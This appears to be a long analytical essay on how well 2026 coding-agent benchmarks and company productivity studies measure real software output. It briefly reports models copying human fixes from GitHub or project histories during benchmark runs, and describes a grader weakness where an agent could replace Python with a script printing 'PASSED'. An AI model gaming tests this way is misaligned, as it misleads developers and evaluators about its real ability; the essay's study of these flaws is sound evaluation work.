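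100 − (27.4 − 4.1) = 76.7% and 100 − (34.1 − 9.4) = 75.3%.

Fable 5 exceeded both figures by about 26 to 37 tasks. OpenAI's probe found much less verbatim recall on this benchmark, so memory of the fixes is a weaker explanation here than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents may instead have guessed well or looked up the answers during the test.

There is direct evidence of such copying, though not by Fable 5. While repairing the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that an unnamed leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks, so the number of copied answers overstates how much the copying helped. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the benchmark's 731 tasks.

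### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks with help from AI agents and 23 hired engineers, who spent 404 hours on the review. Whenever the engineers changed a task description to correct a reported fault, a colleague who had seen neither the old description nor the human fix had to solve the task from the new description alone. The researchers repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

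| Main fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or test machine is faulty | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Description gives away part of the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too thin | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

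The 480 tasks make up two thirds of the benchmark, but that share isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 30%. Nearly half of the changes were repairs to grading files. Many of these repairs only restricted a test run to the relevant part of a project so that it wouldn't run out of time or memory.

A single overly strict test can fail a good patch. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, two agents followed the instructions and reported an app's name as "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the human fix removed the ending, which the task description didn't mention. Tests that check too little can also pass a bad patch. One task asked for a new cache, which stores data so that a program can find it again quickly. The tests checked only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

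The original grading software was also easy to exploit. It ran in the container the agent had just used, so an agent could pass without changing the project's code by replacing Python with a short script that printed "PASSED". In the new version, the grader copies the agent's patch into a clean container and runs the tests there.

Both kinds of fault have a large effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests to stop requiring unstated details, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, to the score of each of the top 30 submissions. Some of the gain may come from tests that became too lenient, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

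In the other direction, Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, an earlier project that added stricter tests and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. The top submissions solve about 375 of the 500 tasks on average, so a 20% reduction would remove about 75. Although the two corrections are of similar size, the original scores are still inaccurate because the errors affect different tasks and agents. The stricter tests changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

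Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with network access blocked, failing four. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Such high scores suggest that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures. The scores are also inflated for some models, because Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and checking whether the task was at fault for each failure. Tasks that these two models failed were therefore more likely to be repaired or removed. The longer task descriptions also leave agents less to work out for themselves.

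### Leaked answers, faulty tests and similar training

These problems and benchmark-targeted training have different causes and remedies, though people often treat them as one problem.

A task has leaked if its answer is in the agent's training data, or if the agent can find the answer online or in the project's history during the test. Blocking the network and deleting later changes from the project's history stop the agent from looking up the answer, but not from using one it memorized in training. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks have been public since September 2025, so a newer model could still use memorized answers to some tasks under V2's stricter rules. To rule out memorization, researchers need private tasks or tasks written after the model's training data was collected.

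A faulty test gives the wrong grade even to an agent that has never seen the task. Someone has to repair the test, because new tasks don't help if people build them just as carelessly. Leaks and faulty tests can also combine. In the `edit_only` task, leaked knowledge let GPT-5.2 pass a test that was unfair to agents without it.

Developers can also raise a score without leaked or faulty tasks by training on similar tasks, as the open projects of 2024 and 2025 did. The gain should carry over to new tasks with perfect tests, as long as the agent is still fixing reported bugs and being graded by hidden tests. Even a benchmark with no leaks or faults therefore can't show whether the agent has improved at anything else, and neither audit examined this.

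### The headline benchmarks in late 2026

By December 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro revealed little about differences among the best models. V2 still separates weaker models, with scores starting at 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Dan and colleagues picked out 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though each task is worth about two percentage points.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because some models had copied answers from the projects' histories. It switched to DeepSWE, a test from Datacurve that shares its name with Together AI's model. The Decoder reports that after the switch, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77. The models hadn't changed,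 but anyone choosing an agent by its rank would have chosen differently because one test in the index was replaced.

Other new tests leave more room for improvement. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond in June, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best result on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at the time, 43.5%. But a low score doesn't prove that a test is sound. SWE-Bench Pro also looked difficult at 23.3%, and auditors found many of its faults only once agents were good enough for them to matter.

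When a benchmark measures speed instead of correctness, an agent's score on some tasks may depend on which computer the tester uses. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents try to make programs run faster. They ran the human solutions three times on each of four types of computer and checked whether these still met the benchmark's own standard for a speedup. In one benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 solutions met it every time, because the typical human solution made almost no difference to speed. In the other two, 39 of 102 and 411 of 498 did.

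OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It also recommends keeping tasks private and having trained people grade the results, as in GDPval. This would deal with many of the faults above, but it costs far more than collecting old pull requests, and outsiders can't inspect a private test for mistakes.

### Why METR finds capabilities harder to measure

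METR's time horizons, which measure models by how long people need for the same tasks, have a different limit. To estimate a time horizon, researchers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. When a new model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks and on assumptions about how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported in March that this was already happening. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

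Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too, especially for long tasks that few people have attempted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours could really be about four hours or 23. The growth rate is much more reliable, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

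METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new test for AI models. Its full title also includes the claim that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that capabilities on tasks with automatically checkable answers are still growing exponentially. Models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

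Models are also improving at such work. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But a few experts made these judgments on a coarse scale. The ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and repeating them for every new model takes a lot of skilled labor. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

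OpenAI reported a similar gap the same week. Its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks were both harder to do and harder to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

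## 2026: coding gains and finished software in company data

Faulty tests and leaked answers explain part of the gap between an agent's score and its usefulness. Another part has little to do with the agent, because writing code is only one step in making software. Several large studies published in 2026 examined what happened to the later steps after AI sped up coding. They cover far more people than METR's randomized trials, but the tools were not randomly assigned, so the reliability of the estimates depends on the comparison groups.

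### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a new feature takes ten hours of work. Three go into writing code, and seven into finding out what the customer wants, designing, testing, reviewing and releasing. An agent then makes the coding three times as fast, so it takes one hour instead of three. The job still takes eight hours, and 10 / 8 = 1.25, so the whole job is only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the speedup of the whole job is

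1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, seven hours would remain, so the job would be at most 1.43 times as fast. The gain shrinks further if the agent's code takes longer to check. One extra hour of review reduces the speedup to 1.11, and two extra hours eliminate it.

That calculation assumes that people can spend the hours they save on the next job. In a company, different people usually write and review a change, so a queue can form. Say a team submits 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 25. If agents double the submissions to 40, the team merges 25% more, and 15 pull requests join the queue every week.

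### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the coding gain reaches each later stage. They combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the later year were probably using it privately.

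Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on a remote machine brought it to 180%. For developers with all three kinds of tool, the effect fades from stage to stage:

| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
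| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*.

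Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on what it receives, and *σ* how easily extra input can replace human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3, so more code is a poor substitute for the time it takes to review and integrate it. If *θ* is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by a factor of (0.5/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by a factor of only 1.26. A tool therefore helps more if it enters late in the process. An agent that produces a whole pull request leaves fewer human stages to follow than one that speeds up typing.

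The developers chose when to adopt, and someone who adopts an agent may be about to start a busy period anyway. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues required the matched developer to be active on the same date and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their 40% for autocomplete is higher than the 26% that Cui and colleagues found in randomized company trials, although the first figure counts commits and the second counts pull requests. The number of releases is also a rough measure, since a release can contain more than it used to, and most company software never appears in public GitHub data.

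They also checked whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for free software. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to find an audience; the data are consistent with both explanations.

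Chen and Stratton find a similar result in company data. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, often because some took longer to get security and legal approval, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

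After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Autocomplete-style assistants had much smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and tasks that teams had marked as resolved in their tracking software, which happens once the code is running for users. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates for agents rule out a gain of more than 12%.

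Not everyone at an adopting firm uses the agent, which dilutes all of these estimates, but it dilutes the coding and output gains equally and so doesn't explain why one is larger. Bigger tasks don't seem to explain the difference either. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task and found no change in the average. However, the comparison stops in March 2026, when some projects that engineers had begun with agents may still have been unfinished.

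### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the company's 802 developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

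The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. In their analysis, He and colleagues don't attribute all of that increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average gain over the whole period after adoption at 14% to 18%, compared with 42% in the simplest comparison. Neither of the lower figures is clearly different from zero. Output clearly rose, but how much of the rise was due to AI is quite uncertain.

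The developers don't seem to have gamed the announced target, for example by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

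AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, whose developers worked on large, old projects. But the company's newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the whole difference. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 per pull request.

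Microsoft engineers had used GitHub Copilot in their code editors for years when, in early 2026, many of them got two agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. They forecast how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the records of engineers who never used either.

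The adopters merged 24% more than the forecast, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted through the four months of the study, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the two intervals overlap widely. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that the benefit vanished by the third month. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found an effect of −1.1%, close to the zero expected if the method works.

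That check can't rule out every difference between eager adopters and everyone else. Engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, but a week full of easy tasks could produce the same pattern. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They acknowledge that this may have shaped the study, and that a merged pull request is not the same as value delivered.

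All these studies end by April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5, so none of them measured how today's best models affect finished output.

### Where the work piles up

Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

The company with the doubling target responded to the same pressure by shifting much of the reviewing to AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely. The share of pull requests with a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%, and the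 typical reviewer approved twice as many changes without commenting. Even so, pull requests labeled as AI-written waited longer in review than comparable ones by the same developer.

He and colleagues found no sign that lighter review let more bugs through. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks. These measures are coarse. They would miss a security hole that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but will be hard to change later.

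Other companies seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects at 224 organizations that develop AI. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for the others. The gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so a few busy contributors probably cause it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code, which suggests that reviewers were generally stretched.

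*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and its interviews suggest that rising volume pushed teams towards AI review. If AI review works, it could ease the bottleneck without more reviewers. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to help with the later stages, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). But Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two models with similar training may overlook the same mistake. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk, so that documentation changes get through quickly while dangerous ones need independent tests and a trial release to a few users.

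### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some projects avoid much of this. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude port about 535,000 lines of it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The port took 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) puts the cost of the model at $165,000.

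No benchmark task in wide use comes near that size, and a skilled team would have needed far longer. But the job resembled a benchmark in that the old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun had a large set of tests for comparing the two. Nobody had to find out what users wanted or design anything. Most of the kind of work that took up the seven hours outside coding in the earlier example had been done for Bun years before.

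People disagree about how much the tests can show. According to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asked why the tests missed the bugs in the Zig version if they are good enough to make a million lines of unreviewed Rust safe. Part of the answer is that the Rust compiler also checks the code. Many of the old bugs came from using memory after the program had released it, or releasing it twice, and Rust turns many such mistakes into errors that stop the program from compiling. Neither the compiler nor the tests would catch a wrong result in a case that no test covers. Kelley has a stake in the argument, since Bun was a prominent user of Zig, and in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) he blames the old bugs mainly on poor programming at Bun.

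Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the port since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy of Claude Code. This is strong evidence that the new code works well enough for a widely used product, and running in such a product is a much harder test than a private demonstration.

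The stable public release took much longer. Lockwood found no new release by 27 July, 11 weeks after the last one, although Willison notes that an early test version was available. Over 18 days in July, the number of open pull requests from Bun's own bot almost doubled, from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that by mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests and Sumner had postponed the release several times. The delay doesn't mean the port had failed, because the new version involved far more than translating old code. Bun's team said it would also fix over 3,000 issues. But agents were now producing changes faster than the project could merge or close them, much as in the company studies.

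### Research at Anthropic

The companies that build the models have the strongest reasons to use them well. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project and had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.0% a year before (two of only 101 days). Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

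Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, points out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. By Amdahl's law, an eightfold rise would require coding to have filled at least seven eighths of the engineers' time. More plausibly, AI also sped up other parts of the job, or engineers now merge code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

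METR tried to measure the effect on research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

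The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. After October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

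METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, since one fifth of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. METR thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year, so the limits on ordinary software companies may not apply to a laboratory in the same way.

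Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of material that METR itself says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

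In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers with access to the private version learned more. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote there that the true figure was plausibly above 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

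The assessment is good evidence that something at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence about useful research. The index measures success on tasks with clear answers, and benchmark scores could have risen faster partly because of better training for such tasks.

### The "37% gap"

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) didn't measure the gap between laboratory and real-world performance, although it contains the figure, often repeated in writing about AI in business, that agents do 37% worse in real use. The paper proposes a scheme called CLEAR for judging agents on cost, speed, accuracy, safety and reliability. Mehta ran six agents on 300 test tasks and had 15 specialists rate on a five-point scale how ready the results were for use. Nobody deployed the agents, so the paper's correlation with "production success" is a correlation with those ratings.

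Mehta cites a paper from Amazon's cloud division for the 37% but names the wrong authors. In that paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Shu, Das and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 90 scenarios, 30 each in travel planning, mortgages and software development. A language model played the customer, another simulated the tools, and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded.

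| Scenarios | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Software | 90% | 53% | 37 |

The well-known 37-point gap, in the bottom row, means that a single agent failed 11 more of the 30 simulated software conversations than a team did. It was the largest of three differences. Both the single agent and the team were tested in the laboratory with models from 2024, so the gap is not evidence about deployment.

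### Two kinds of lag

Finished work can lag behind benchmark scores for two reasons. The agent may be less capable than its score suggests, as when it passes a project's tests with code that the maintainers would reject. Or the agent may do good work in an organization that can't review, release or sell more of it. A better model or better training would help in the first case. In the second, a company would gain more from hiring reviewers, automating its tests or choosing its projects more carefully, and a better coding agent could just add to the backlog.

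The 2026 studies contain signs of both. At the company with the doubling target, merged work rose a lot and developers didn't have to undo more of it, so the agents' code was probably decent and the limit was reviewers' time. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after agents were introduced, which suggests that the code itself was part of the problem.

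The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose a reviewer has 15 hours a week and needs half an hour for a clean pull request, enough time for 30 a week. If the agent's mistakes add 15 minutes to each, the reviewer gets through only 20, and a shortage that looks organizational is partly the agent's fault. A company can get a fair idea of which problem it has from its own records. Pull requests that are repeatedly sent back for changes suggest a problem with the agent, while those that wait days for review and then pass unchanged suggest a shortage of reviewers.

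## 2026: does training for one benchmark improve other skills?

Practice on SWE-bench-style tasks can raise an agent's score even without leaked answers or faulty tests. To find out whether this practice improves other skills, researchers measure transfer, the improvement on kinds of task that the training didn't include.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Because Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they reasoned that models trained for the benchmark should also do better at other programming tasks in Django if that training builds general skill.

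### Three other tasks in Django

Shibaev and colleagues took a version of Django from April 2022 and picked 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) for testing. They set three tasks for each:

- In method generation, the model gets the file with the method's body removed and a description of what the method should do. It has to write the body.
- In method completion, the model gets the file up to about halfway through the method, with no added description, and has to write the rest.
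- In program repair, one method in the file is broken. The model gets the whole file and the error output of the failing tests, and has to find the broken method and rewrite it.

The researchers chose the tests for grading each method by replacing its body with a line that returns nothing and recording which of Django's own tests then failed. They left out methods for which no test failed. For the repair task, most of the broken methods were failed attempts by three other models. The median length of the methods is four lines.

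They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles that involve no existing codebase.

They gave these tests to seven public models that developers had trained on bug-fixing tasks like those in SWE-bench. Five come from the open projects of 2024 and 2025: two from R2E-Gym, two from SWE-smith, and DeepSWE. The other two are OpenHands LM 32B and Skywork-SWE. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools or a harness. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model its developers started from.

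| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
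| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Skywork-SWE is a typical case. Training raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 7.0% to 38.0%, or from 35 solved tasks to 190. On the 1,418 other tasks, the trained model solved 15 fewer than before. It wrote 247 of the 359 missing methods correctly, up from 230, but it completed 207 half-written methods instead of 216, repaired 150 broken ones instead of 170, and solved 93 puzzles instead of 96.

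All seven models' SWE-bench scores rose, by 13 to 33 points. Of their 28 scores on the other tests, 18 fell and ten rose. According to the paper's text, five of the seven models got worse on most of the other tests, but its table shows four. The two R2E-Gym models each improved on two tests and declined on two.

That 18 scores fell and ten rose is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. If every score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 18 of 28 would fall about 9% of the time. Half of the changes are smaller than three points, and on a test with 359 items, a single score near 50% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Shibaev and colleagues describe the results as no general improvement with occasional declines. The lack of large gains is more informative, since no score outside SWE-bench rose by more than 4.7 points.

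The results also differ by task, with method generation improving in six of the seven models and completion and repair each getting worse in six. The gain in generation may be real, but it is small. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, solved 239 generation tasks, compared with 230 for its starting model. It solved 26 tasks that the starting model failed, but failed 17 that the starting model solved, a difference that chance could easily produce.

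The decline in repair is more surprising, because repairing a broken method seems similar to fixing a bug. But a SWE-bench agent can search the project, run code and revise its patch, while the model here has to answer at once from one file and an error message.

### Training on one Django task at a time

The public models differ in their training data and techniques, so Shibaev and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on each Django task separately, using 3,180 other methods from the same version of Django. They kept related classes together when splitting the data, so that a model wouldn't train on methods closely related to the test methods.

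All six models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, five scores rose and 13 fell. Training the larger model on completion raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% but lowered its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%. Training on repair, however, improved generation scores at both model sizes, by 5.0 and 2.8 points.

In this experiment the training and test tasks came from the same codebase, so unfamiliar code can't explain the poor transfer. The researchers used standard training settings and did not tune them. A different training method, such as one that mixed in some ordinary programming exercises, might have done less damage.

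### Testing agents without their tools

Some of the declines came from answers in the wrong format. SWE-agent-LM-7B had learned to wrap its code in the markup that an agent uses to call a tool, and the grader couldn't run the result. In method generation, this made the model get 113 answers wrong that the starting model had got right. Across all seven models and the three Django tasks, 47% of the lost answers either couldn't be run by the grader or had faulty indentation. The remaining 53% had other errors, such as code that gave the wrong result.

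Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, had most of the trouble following instructions and account for 87% of the total decline on the Django tasks. The other five lost an average of only 1.6 points per task, so it is fairer to say that they didn't improve than that they got worse.

The missing harness matters more because people use these models as agents. Shibaev and colleagues tested method generation inside the SWE-agent harness, where the agent had to open the file itself and add the missing method within ten steps. The trained models did far better there than the models they were trained from.

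| Model | In the harness, ten steps | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5% | 5.9% |

Training on bug fixes raised the larger model's score inside the harness by 31 points on a task it had never practiced. The paper's headline result omits this substantial transfer. The same model gained only 2.5 points when it answered directly, so the training probably improved its ability to work as an agent rather than its ability to write Python.

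The researchers object that the harness is a poor choice for this task, because even the untrained model does better without it. When they allowed SWE-agent-LM-32B 75 steps, it reached 63.5%, about the same as the untrained model's direct answers. They didn't test the untrained model with 75 steps, so some of the untrained model's 31-point disadvantage may come from needing more steps than it was allowed.

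### Which training carries over to other agent tasks

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, compared the same kinds of training with the models working as agents throughout. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests, and Commit-0, where it builds a software library. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
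|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

All three bug-fixing datasets made the model slightly better at building libraries, but two of them made it clearly worse at writing tests. So even with a harness, training on bug fixing did not reliably improve other software skills.

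The last row shows that other training can do better. The Hybrid-Gym data consist of four kinds of exercise, none of which is a complete bug fix. In the first, the agent gets a description of a function, finds the function among thousands of others and writes a comment there. In the second, it reads a bug report and leaves a comment with a plan at the right place in the code. In the third, it finds everything that a function calls, and in the fourth, it rewrites a function whose body is missing. Training on these exercises raised the SWE-bench score by 25.4 points and also improved the other two scores.

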